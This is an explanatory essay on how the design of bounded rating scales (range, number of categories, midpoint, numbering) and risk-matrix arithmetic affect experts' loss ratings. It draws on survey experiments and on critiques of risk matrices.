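# Rating scales for expert judgments of loss: how range, number of categories and the midpoint change the answers

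## What an expert does when rating a loss, and what the designer of the scale decides

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining specialists' judgments about quantities for which data are scarce. Governments, companies and researchers use it when they must make a decision before better measurements exist. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes the results as reasoned judgments, often in the form of subjective probability distributions (statements of how likely the expert thinks each possible value is). It also warns against using elicitation as a cheap replacement for the underlying science. Experts are often asked about losses from rare or new events because such events leave few records. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, notes that data on emerging risks are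 typically scarce for magnitude as well as likelihood.

It would be most informative to ask the expert for an amount, such as a number of dollars or deaths. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend this for measurable quantities, typically asking for three points from the expert's probability distribution for each one. They describe constructed scales, such as a scale of pilot fatigue, as often vague and subjective.

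Many risk assessments use a bounded scale, which is a set of levels or a line with a lowest and a highest point. A loss rating is the expert's mark on that scale, which shows how severe they think the damage from an event would be. Assessments use these scales partly to save effort. Hanea and colleagues pass on the advice that 20 questions are a reasonable load for one day of elicitation. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious threats to the country, holds 95 risks, and officials consider seven kinds of impact for each, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Estimating a number for each kind of impact from each risk would take 665 questions, or about 33 days at that rate.

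Rating scales also let experts compare losses that have no common unit, such as deaths, bankruptcies and the erosion of democratic norms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI and gave them a single rubric, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), that covered ten areas of harm. Scales are sometimes used because an amount would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) mentions elicitations whose subject did not warrant statistical estimates. The organisers often used qualitative scales instead, though these were for likelihood, not severity.

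### One judgment, from belief to mark

Take an invented case. A regulator asks an expert how much financial damage a week-long failure of a regional payment system would do. No such failure is on record. After some thought the expert arrives at a belief centred on $30 million: she thinks the loss as likely to exceed that figure as to fall short of it. The form in front of her has five levels with tenfold steps:

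| Level | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | below $1 million |
| 2 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | above $1 billion |

Survey researchers have a standard account of how a respondent arrives at an answer, such as an expert's rating of 3 for a loss. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, proposed that the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs, combines them into a judgment and then selects a response. Selecting a response involves matching the judgment to one of the options, and sometimes editing it. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found the model still productive but thought it needed additions to account for respondents' motivation and the social side of being questioned. The stages are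 most useful as a list of places where error can enter, and there is little direct evidence that people work through them in order.

The model and the evidence for it come from attitude surveys of the public. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Among people who had just answered a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% of those who had first answered neutral questions. Apparently some respondents took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect. An expert on payment systems knows far more about her subject than those respondents knew about the bill, so a shift of that size seems unlikely if the question is precise. But if the wording is only a phrase like "severity of the damage", she has to decide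 whether to count the shops that could not take payments, and earlier questions could well determine her choice.

Numbers that an expert sees while forming a belief can also influence it. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked participants in his training courses for two probabilities: that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. On a rating scale, an "anchor" is a description or number that defines a point on the scale, such as "1 to 99 deaths". An anchor in dollars could still cause anchoring in the psychological sense, because the expert sees the number before she answers.

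She then has to reduce the belief to one value, which could be the most likely amount, the median or the mean. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the loss is between $2.2 million and $417 million, and her belief follows a lognormal curve, which looks like an ordinary bell curve when equal distances on the axis represent equal ratios. Her median *m* is $30 million, and her spread *σ* (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss) is 1.6. Her most likely amount is *m*·exp(−*σ*²), or about $2.3 million, which is level 2. Her median is level 3. The small chance of a very large loss raises her mean, *m*·exp(*σ*²/2), to about $108 million, which is level 4. Unless the question specifies which summary to use, two experts with this same belief can give ratings two levels apart.

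Some designers specify which outcome to rate. The UK government rates the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under that instruction, the expert would look towards the top of her range, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and enter a 4.

If the scale prints dollar amounts beside each level, the expert only has to find the row that matches her estimate. If it gives only words ("minor", "moderate", "severe"), she must first decide how much money counts as moderate. Either way, her rating doesn't show how sure she was. She would also have chosen 3 if she had been confident that the loss would be very close to $30 million.

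Last, she may adjust the answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski say people do this to be consistent with earlier answers, to give a socially desirable answer, or because they feel pressure to appear moderate. O'Hagan describes two pressures particular to experts, who may give narrower ranges than their knowledge justifies to demonstrate expertise, or wider ones when they fear the consequences of being wrong. An expert who gives a single rating can't widen or narrow it, but if she fears a conspicuous mistake she could move it towards the middle. On a five-point scale, a 3 can be wrong by at most two levels, while a 1 or a 5 can be wrong by four. This is a conjecture that neither source tested.

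### What the designer settles beforehand

In *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, DeCastellarnau (2017) drew on 88 publications and counted 83 options open to the designer of a response scale. Fewer than ten of them matter much when experts rate losses.

Scale range is the span of losses between a scale's lowest and highest points. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), economic costs in the millions of pounds score 1 and costs in the tens of billions score 5. A loss in the tens of millions scores 2, labelled "limited". The expert's $30 million is somewhat less in pounds but still in the tens of millions, so her rating moves from the middle of one scale to the lower part of another, although she has learned nothing new about payment systems.

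Anchors are also hard to match when one scale covers several kinds of harm. The register's levels for deaths (1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, more than 1,000) rise roughly fivefold at each step, while its levels for cost rise tenfold. Going from 2 to 4 therefore means about 25 times as many deaths but 100 times as much money. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how officials then combine the scores for the seven kinds of impact into one overall score. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own rubric. They placed "authoritarian lock-in" at the top level, together with more than one million deaths, but say it might belong nearer to 100 million. They add that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across their reference line of a 10% probability of catastrophe.

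The designer also chooses the number of categories, which determines whether the scale has a midpoint. The midpoint is the central category if the number of categories is odd, or the centre if the scale is a line. A scale with an even number of categories has no central category. To reduce the invented scale to four levels while keeping the outer boundaries at $1 million and $1 billion, the designer has to divide the range between them into two levels. If both levels have the same ratio of upper to lower boundary, the dividing point is about $32 million. The expert whose estimate is $30 million now marks 2, and a colleague whose estimate is $35 million marks 3, although both marked 3 on the five-level scale. If the designer had instead merged the top two levels of the original scale, both would have marked 3 out of 4, which is in the upper half.

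The number of categories has another effect if experts spread probability over the levels, as Saeri and colleagues had them do, instead of choosing one. Their probabilities tend to shift towards an equal share for each category, which is known as partition dependence. O'Hagan saw signs of it when he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who had a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077. Those who had the same range split into two categories gave them a combined average of 0.104. He says the sample is small and proves nothing by itself.

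The designer can offer a slider, or visual analogue scale, instead of categories. This is a continuous line on which the expert marks a position. On a slider from 0 to 100, the mark depends on how the expert imagines the line. If she takes 0 as $1 million and 100 as $1 billion, with equal distances for equal ratios, $30 million belongs at 49. If she takes 0 as no loss and 100 as $1 billion, with equal distances for equal amounts, it belongs at 3. A slider with words at its ends and no amounts allows both readings. DeCastellarnau reports that people often round their answers on continuous numeric scales to multiples of five, which would move the 49 to 50, the midpoint.

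| Scale | Mark for a loss of $30 million |
|---|---|
| Invented scale, five levels | 3 |
| Invented scale, four levels, cut at $32 million | 2 |
| Slider, equal distances for equal ratios | 49 |
| Slider, equal distances for equal amounts | 3 |
| UK government register, economic cost | 2 |

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. DeCastellarnau cites many who argue that it makes data less complete and less informative, and finds the evidence on data quality divided. Experts may see the option differently from the public. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that participants rating the risks of two flame retardants wanted a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". The form offered them only "very low confidence", and they considered the distinction very important. Saeri and colleagues had a similar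 problem when they asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, for which their rubric had no column. Several experts noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgment of how much the risk mattered. The researchers, who learned of the problem only from the written comments, left those ratings out of their main figures.

### Order, distance and the meaning of the middle

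An ordinal scale has categories in a definite order, but the steps between them need not be equal. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences. The invented scale is ordinal in dollars. Going from $3 million to $30 million and going from $30 million to $300 million each raise the mark by one, but the first adds $27 million and the second adds $270 million. The three inner levels are equally wide when measured as ratios. The two outer levels are open-ended, so losses of $1.1 billion and $500 billion both get a mark of 5.

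What an analyst may do with a panel's marks follows from this. The panel median, the middle answer when one lines up the experts' answers from lowest to highest, relies on order alone. An average of the level numbers treats all steps as equal. (The panel median has no connection with the scale's midpoint, and a panel that expects a disaster can have a median of 5.)

Survey researchers also distinguish scales by their poles. A bipolar scale runs between two opposites through a neutral point, for example from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". A unipolar scale runs from none to much of one thing and, according to DeCastellarnau, has no neutral midpoint. Loss severity is unipolar because it runs from no loss to an enormous one and excludes gains. Its middle therefore stands for a moderate loss, and the UK government names its five levels minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic.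 An expert who marks the middle is making a claim about the size of the loss. In the payment example that claim is fairly exact, because $30 million lies almost at the centre of level 3 when distances on the scale represent ratios.

It is less certain that experts always use the middle in this way. People often see bipolar scales in customer surveys and opinion polls, and may read the middle of a loss scale as neutral out of habit. DeCastellarnau also cites the possibility that respondents take the middle as the typical case and place their answer relative to it. On a list of hazards, a 3 would then mean "about as bad as the others".

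### Three common pieces of advice

Risk analysts often worry about centring, the piling up of answers in or near the middle of a scale. A middle score can come from an expert who is sure or from one who is unsure. The payment expert would have marked 3 whether her range ran from $25 million to $35 million or from $2.2 million to $417 million. The common advice to read a middle score as a sign of uncertainty is therefore sound only if experts who mark the middle tend to be less sure than experts who mark elsewhere.

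Designers are also advised to use an even number of categories, so that experts cannot choose the midpoint to avoid taking a side. This helps if those experts do lean one way and were withholding it. But an expert who expects a moderate loss has to rate it too high or too low, depending on where the designer put the boundary between the two middle categories.

The third recommendation is to replace categories with a slider to capture finer detail. A slider does yield more distinct answers, but this is a gain only to the extent that a 49 and a 56 come from different beliefs about the loss, rather than from rounding or different ideas about what the line represents. Most controlled experiments relevant to these three recommendations used members of the public answering attitude questions, often on bipolar scales whose middle does mean "neutral", so we can only infer how the results apply to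 experts rating losses.

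## What arithmetic shows about bounded scales

Some effects of a rating scale follow from the number of levels, the amounts those levels stand for and what the analyst does with the marks. These effects therefore apply to specialists rating losses as much as to members of the public answering attitude questions. The only assumption about the expert is that she wants her mark to be close to the truth.

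### Why ignorance gives a middle score

Suppose an expert has no idea how severe a loss would be and gives each of five levels a probability of 20%. If she marks level *a* and the true level is *k*, her error is |*a* − *k*| levels. Marking 3 gives an expected error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5, or 1.2 levels. Marking 2 or 4 gives 1.4, and marking 1 or 5 gives 2.0. She therefore minimizes her expected error by marking 3, so a midpoint answer need not be a sign of timidity or laziness.

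An expert who is certain of a moderate loss also marks 3:

| Belief | Expected error of marking 3 | Of marking 2 or 4 | Of marking 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of level 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% on each level | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Even chance of levels 1 and 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that any median of the forecaster's probability distribution minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error. For the flat belief, the median and mean are both 3. For the even chance of 1 and 5, every mark has the same expected absolute error, but 3 has the lowest expected squared error. If the expert cares only about hitting the exact level, the middle has no advantage under a flat belief, because every mark has an 80% chance of being wrong.

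An expert who knows nothing about the correct answer has only a weak reason to choose the middle of a five-level scale, since choosing 2 instead of 3 raises the expected error by only 0.2 of a level. If every position on a slider from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be correct, the expected error is 25 points for an answer of 50 and 26 points for an answer of 40 or 60. Ignorance alone would therefore produce a broad cluster of answers around the centre. A tall spike at exactly 50 must have some other cause, such as rounding.

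Uncertainty also moves marks away from the ends of a scale. Suppose an expert gives level 5 a probability of 40%, level 4 30%, level 3 20% and level 2 10%. Level 5 is the most likely, but marking it gives an expected error of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for marking level 4. Her uncertainty can only lower the mark, because the scale has no level 6. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that people tend to avoid extreme positions and suggests sometimes adding a more extreme level to counter this. Some of this avoidance would appear even among experts who had no reluctance to use the ends.

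The answer that represents ignorance depends on the scale. If the payment expert thought every amount from zero to $1 billion equally likely, she would put a 90% chance on level 4 of the invented scale ($100 million to $1 billion) and mark 4. She would mark 3 only if she thought every level equally likely, and the designer chose the levels. On the UK government's scale for economic costs, level 3 means hundreds of millions of pounds. An expert with no idea of the loss who marks 3 on both scales appears to estimate tens of millions on one and hundreds of millions on the other, but both figures come from the scales' designers.

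A middle mark is still some evidence of ignorance. Suppose 20 of 100 ratings come from experts with a flat belief, who all mark 3, and the other 80 come from confident experts and are spread evenly over the five levels. Then 20 of the 36 marks of 3 (56%) come from ignorance, and none of the 1s or 5s do. But if 48 of the 80 confident experts expect a moderate loss, only 20 of the 68 marks of 3 (29%) come from ignorance. To choose between these two figures, the analyst would need to know how many of the hazards are moderate, which is what the ratings were supposed to establish.

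### An even number of levels splits the pile

If an expert thinks all six levels are equally likely, marking 3 gives an expected error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/6, or 1.5. Marking 4 also gives 1.5, while marking 2 or 5 gives 1.83 and marking 1 or 6 gives 2.5. Levels 3 and 4 are both medians of her belief, so her views about the loss give her no reason to choose one over the other.

As Krisper notes, every answer on a scale with no middle category falls on the lower or the higher side, but an expert who doesn't know the answer has no leaning to report. If such experts choose between 3 and 4 at random, the answers that would have collected in a middle category split into two smaller groups.

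In a small panel, random answers can look like a shared leaning. If ten experts with no opinion each choose 3 or 4 by tossing a coin, the chance that at least seven choose the same number is 34%. An analyst who assumed that everyone had taken a position because the scale had no midpoint would report a leaning in about a third of such panels, although none of the experts had one.

Removing the central category also doesn't prevent a central result for the panel. With an even number of experts, the median is usually the value halfway between the two middle answers. If five experts mark 3 and five mark 4 on a six-level scale, the median is 3.5, the centre of the scale. Five marks of 1 and five of 6 give the same median, so it can come from a panel in near agreement or complete disagreement. With eleven experts, the median has to be one of the levels on the form.

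### Range against resolution

A designer who wants to cover both small losses and enormous ones has to make the categories wide or numerous. If a scale covers *D* powers of ten with *k* categories of equal ratio, the upper limit of each category is 10^(*D*/*k*) times its lower limit. From $1,000 to $1 trillion is nine powers of ten:

| Categories | Upper limit divided by lower limit | Category that contains $30 million |
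|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | $4.0 million to $251 million |
| 9 | 10 | $10 million to $100 million |
| 10 | 7.9 | $4.0 million to $31.6 million |
| 30 | 2.0 | $15.8 million to $31.6 million |

On the five-category version, a $5 million loss and a $250 million loss get the same mark. Whether this matters depends on how well the expert could have told them apart. The payment expert's 90% range ran from $2.2 million to $417 million, and the standard deviation of her belief was about 0.7 powers of ten. If an analyst replaces her median with the centre of its category, the rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of the category's width divided by √12. Using ten categories instead of five would help her somewhat, but using more than ten would help very little, because the combined standard deviation (found by adding the squares) is about 25% larger than her own with five categories, 7% larger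 with ten and less than 1% larger with thirty.

Using categories would increase a better-informed colleague's error by a larger proportion. If his 90% range ran from $14 million to $64 million (a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten), five categories would nearly triple the error and ten would raise it by about 60%. The number of categories worth having therefore depends on how much the experts know. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* describes a similar trade-off, in which few risk levels give low resolution but more levels can reduce confidence in the final estimate if data are limited.

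The spacing of the categories decides where the resolution goes. Krisper compares ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100 into five levels. With equal widths of 20, values of 0.5 and 15 both fall in level 1. With tenfold steps (up to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100), 0.5 is in level 3 and 15 is in level 5, but 15 and 95 now share a level. Tenfold steps suit losses that vary over many orders of magnitude. They are a poor choice if the decision turns on the difference between 15 and 95. (Whether respondents perceive the steps as the designer intended is a matter for experiments.)

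Many scales avoid the trade-off at the upper end by leaving the top category open. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example in which every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A loss just over $20 million then gets the same mark as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. The open bottom category is less of a problem for adding up money, because two losses in level 1 of the invented scale differ by less than $1 million.

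A small probability in the open category can determine the expected loss. Suppose an expert gives a 99% chance of a $30 million loss and a 1% chance of level 5, the open category. If level 5 means $2 billion to her, the expected loss is about $50 million. If it means $500 billion, the expected loss is about $5 billion. She would fill in the form the same way in both cases. A designer can set a ceiling, such as $1 trillion, but must then add three tenfold levels above $1 billion or make the existing levels wider.

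### What an average of the level numbers measures

Analysts often code the levels as 1, 2, 3 and so on and average the codes, as some large surveys of experts do. Suppose the typical losses for the five levels of the invented scale are $0.3 million, $3 million, $30 million, $300 million and $3 billion. Hazard A is certain to cause a level 3 loss, and hazard B has an even chance of causing a level 1 or a level 5 loss. Both have an average code of 3, but the expected loss is $30 million for A and about $1.5 billion for B, fifty times as much.

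Average codes can also reverse the order of the hazards. If hazard B has a 60% chance of level 1 and a 40% chance of level 5, its average code falls to 2.6, below hazard A's 3. Its expected loss is still $1.2 billion, forty times that of A. Using the median doesn't help, because B's median level is now 1.

When all the steps on a scale have the same ratio, the average code corresponds to the geometric mean of the losses. On a tenfold scale, for example, the codes are base-10 logarithms of the loss, apart from a constant. The geometric mean of $0.3 million and $3 billion is $30 million. Averaging codes can be a reasonable way to combine several experts' best guesses, because one wild overestimate has limited influence. It is the wrong way to summarize what a hazard will cost, because a community that suffers the $3 billion loss has to pay all of it.

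### Multiplying severity by likelihood

Organisations that rank hazards usually ask for both a likelihood and a severity and place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Each cell has a colour or a score. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, finds that the score is most often the product of the numerical codes for the two levels. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* still describes this method for answers on scales from 1 to 5. Engineers who analyse equipment failures multiply three codes, for severity, probability and detectability. The basic objection to multiplying codes, which *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* sets out, is that a 4 need not represent twice as much as a 2.

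Krisper gives an example in which multiplying severity by frequency puts two risks in the wrong order. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On Krisper's scales the car gets a severity of 2 (0.1 to 1 litre) and a frequency of 3 (weekly), for a score of 6. The plane gets a severity of 4 (more than 10 litres) and a frequency of 1 (yearly), for a score of 4. Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper mistakenly puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which understates the reversal.) The error comes partly from the open top category, which gives 100 litres the same severity score as 11, and partly from rounding. If the assessor had rounded twice a year up to "monthly", the plane would have scored 8 and the order would have been right.

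Multiplication causes trouble even without open categories or awkward rounding. Take a five-by-five matrix with tenfold steps on both sides. Moving one level up in severity and one level down in likelihood leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the five hazards below are typically of equal size:

| Likelihood code | Severity code | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
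| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The product is higher for the hazard that is moderate in both likelihood and severity than for the rare catastrophe, although their expected losses are the same. Numbering the levels in the other direction, so that 1 is the worst, gives the same five products, but a low product now means a high risk, so the rare catastrophe moves from the bottom of the list to the top. JPT reports that five of 30 oil and gas papers that used risk matrices numbered the levels this way.

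When each step on a scale is a tenfold increase, adding the codes is correct, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* shows a maritime matrix that does this, and users can read its score as the logarithm of the risk. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), a risk consultant's defence of the method, also adds the codes, but says that multiplying them would give the same functional results. That is nearly true of a five-by-five matrix. Of its 300 pairs of cells, the two methods rank only four in opposite orders, and in another 22 one method ties the cells while the other ranks them. All four reversals compare a hazard coded 1 and 5 with one coded 2 and 3. The first has the higher sum but the lower product. On a ten-by-ten matrix the errors can be much larger. A hazard with codes 3 and 4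 has a product of 12, so it outranks one with codes 1 and 10, even though the second risk is typically ten thousand times as large.

Weights add another arbitrary choice. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity, and notes that the Army gives no reason for them. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted codes, so the weights would not affect the ranking, but the printed scores are sums. For example, an "almost certain" (5) and "negligible" (1) event scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

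### Errors that come from the grid itself

A risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order even without any arithmetic on its category codes. The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), concludes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. An ounce is "negligible", so the first fault rates medium, while ten pounds is at least "marginal", so the second rates high. But the first fault spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

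Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the geometry behind such errors. If risk is probability times impact, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges that cannot follow this curve, so some hazards in a higher-rated cell will be smaller risks than some in a lower-rated one. Cox therefore requires only that every hazard in the top colour be a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom colour. With two further conditions, this allows only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The top right cell is red, the five cells along the left and bottom edges are green, and the other three are yellow. If hazards are spread evenly over the nine cells, only about 12% of pairs consist of one red hazard and one green.

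Risk matrices give worse results when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's demonstration, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and both axes run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, a hazard below 0.5 on both axes rates "low" and has a risk between 0.125 and 0.141. A hazard above 0.5 on one axis rates "medium" but has a risk below 0.125. Every "medium" hazard is therefore smaller than every "low" one, and ranking them at random would be more accurate.

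### How well a matrix works as a rough sorting tool

Defenders of risk matrices say that users only need a rough order. Talbot argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot adds that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs that users would give them. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix as a coarse sift early in a project, to show which safety issues need closer analysis. The ministry acknowledges that adjacent levels usually differ tenfold, so the risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100.

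This defence holds up under good conditions. In a five-by-five matrix with tenfold steps, closed ends and codes that are added together, two hazards whose scores differ by two or more are always in the right order. If hazards fall evenly over the cells, 61% of pairs differ by that much, another 26% differ by one point, and the rest tie. If hazards are also spread evenly within each cell (in terms of ratios), one in 24 of the pairs that differ by one point is in the wrong order. That is about 1% of all pairs, which is good enough for a first sift.

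Vatanpour and colleagues expect rare catastrophes and frequent minor harms to be the common pattern in real lists of hazards, because risk management has already made the most serious events less frequent. If all the expected losses on a list lie within the same power of ten, the same matrix gives them only two different scores. On similar assumptions about how the losses are spread, half the pairs tie and one in six of the others is in the wrong order. This is still better than chance, so Cox's "worse than random" result does not apply to a matrix built this way. When the codes are multiplied, a rare catastrophe scores 5, and 15 of the 25 cells score higher. This error can remove the catastrophe from the top ten, which is much more serious than confusing third place with fourth.

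Vatanpour and colleagues also tried the method on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition that Cox warned about. The matrix still kept its low-rated and medium-rated infections in the right order, but risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points that followed the same trend. They advise against abandoning matrices. The test was lenient because the "true" risks used the same judged severity categories as the matrix, so errors in judging severity could not make the two disagree.

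Users also decide what counts as one hazard, which is a further problem for the sifting defence. Talbot suggests that an organisation might rate a minor injury, a major injury and a death from the same wet kitchen floor as separate risks. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that such splitting makes each part look less risky. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) shows the same effect in weather forecasting, using a matrix that triggers a warning when a severity category reaches a probability of 10%. A forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme weather triggers no warning, although it implies a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. A forecast of 11% for moderate weather and zero for anything worse triggers a yellow warning.

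Their remedy is to make the categories overlap ("moderate or worse", "severe or worse", "extreme") and ask for a probability for each. On the invented scale, the payment expert would give about a 98% chance of a loss above $1 million, 75% above $10 million, 23% above $100 million and 1% above $1 billion. A colleague who was certain of a $30 million loss would answer 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, so the regulator could tell the two beliefs apart.

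## Experiments on scale range, numbers and labels

People take information from a rating scale about what is normal and what the question means. The arithmetic so far has left this out, because it treats the expert's belief as settled before she looks at the scale. Researchers have shown the effect by keeping a question the same and changing only the range or the numbers on the form. One of these experiments used practising doctors instead of members of the public.

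### Television hours under two ranges

In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 adults in West Germany how long they watched television each day. One form had half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Everyone could answer truthfully on either form, and both had a boundary at two and a half hours. On the low-range form, 16.2% of respondents reported watching more than that, compared with 37.5% on the high-range form.

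The range also affected what people thought of their own habits. People who answered on the low range rated television as more important in their lives, and in a second experiment, with 79 employees, those given the low range were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure time. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) explain in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference* that average viewers given the low range ticked a box near the top and concluded that they watched more than most people. The West German average was about two hours a day, which is near the top of the low range and at the bottom of the high one.

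This explanation assumes that respondents treat the range as information. According to Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992), they assume the researcher knows how the behaviour is distributed, so they take the middle of the scale as the usual amount and the ends as the extremes. Most people don't remember how many hours of television they watched, so they use the range to help them estimate. The range influences their answers more when they can recall less.

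A scale's range can also change what people think the question is about. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people reported how often they felt "really irritated". When the scale offered only low frequencies, they assumed that the question was about more serious irritations. Similarly, if the top level of a loss scale is $1 trillion, the payment expert might decide that "a failure of the payment system" means a national collapse, and rate that.

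### Doctors reading the same symptom on two scales

The experiment with doctors tested whether expertise makes people less susceptible to the influence of a scale's range. Schwarz and colleagues recruited 67 hospital doctors in Sweden, with an average of 8.5 years of experience, and 80 first-year medical students. Participants read short reports about fictitious patients who had each ticked how often they had a symptom. They then rated the severity of the symptom from 0 to 10.

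A patient with back pain, for example, always reported it "about twice a week". For some participants this was the second-highest box on the patient's form, and for others it was the second-lowest. The severity ratings from the doctors were:

| Symptom | Patient's tick near the bottom of the range | Patient's tick near the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Aching loins or back | 3.09 | 4.72 |
| Lack of energy | 2.30 | 4.13 |
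| Lack of concentration | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| Trouble falling asleep | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Vomiting | 4.94 | 5.38 |
| Stitches in the chest | 4.39 | 4.50 |

Averaged over the six symptoms, the range moved the doctors' ratings by 1.1 points and the students' by 1.0, although the researchers had expected doctors to be less affected. The effect of the range was statistically reliable for every symptom except stitches in the chest. For three symptoms, the range also changed how strongly participants recommended seeing a doctor.

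Expertise did help when participants named a likely cause. The range affected the students' first answers for three of the six symptoms and the doctors' for none. The doctors apparently had firm knowledge about causes, but no equally firm standard for how severe a twice-weekly backache is.

Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to loss ratings. First, the doctors knew only one symptom per patient, and the researchers think that a fuller history, or routine use of the checklist, would have weakened the effect. Second, the researchers varied the range on the patient's form, while the doctors' own severity scale stayed at 0 to 10. In a loss elicitation, the range in question is on the scale the expert uses to answer.

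A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that people rely less on the range when they have another standard in mind. Students read that a woman watched two to two and a half hours of television a day, then judged how satisfied she was with her leisure time. They rated her satisfaction at 5.3 out of 11 when her answer was near the bottom of the range on her form and 3.9 when it was near the top. Students who had first reported their own viewing did not show this pattern and seemed to compare her with themselves. However, the groups who reported their own viewing differed in how much they watched, so the result is only suggestive.

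### The same words with different numbers

Changing the numbers beside the categories can change the answers even if the words and the number of categories stay the same. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of 1,032 German adults who rated their success in life on an 11-step ladder. The bottom step meant "not at all successful" and the top "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to +5 for others.

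On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose one of the six lowest steps, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 ladder. With both ladders recoded as 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second. The share choosing the central step was 20% when it was numbered 5 and 9% when it was numbered 0.

In a follow-up with 101 students, the effect was about as large for ratings of their parents as for ratings of themselves. This suggests that a dislike of giving oneself a negative score is not the whole explanation, since the effect should then be weaker when people rate someone else. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers and guessed at the facts behind them. They guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month when he had rated his satisfaction with his health at −4 on the −5 to +5 scale, but 1.0 times when he had given the equivalent answer, 1 on the 0 to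 10 scale.

Schwarz and colleagues conclude that people use the numbers to interpret the words. People take "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it is numbered 0, and failure when it is numbered −5. The researchers advise using numbers that start at zero for unipolar scales, such as those for loss severity. Few designers would put negative numbers on a loss scale, but they might have to choose between numbering five levels from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 5. By the same reasoning, an expert might take 0 to mean no loss and 1 to mean a small loss, and so choose the lowest level less often when it is numbered 0. The experiments did not test this, and printing an amount beside each level should prevent it.

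### What a bounded scale steadies

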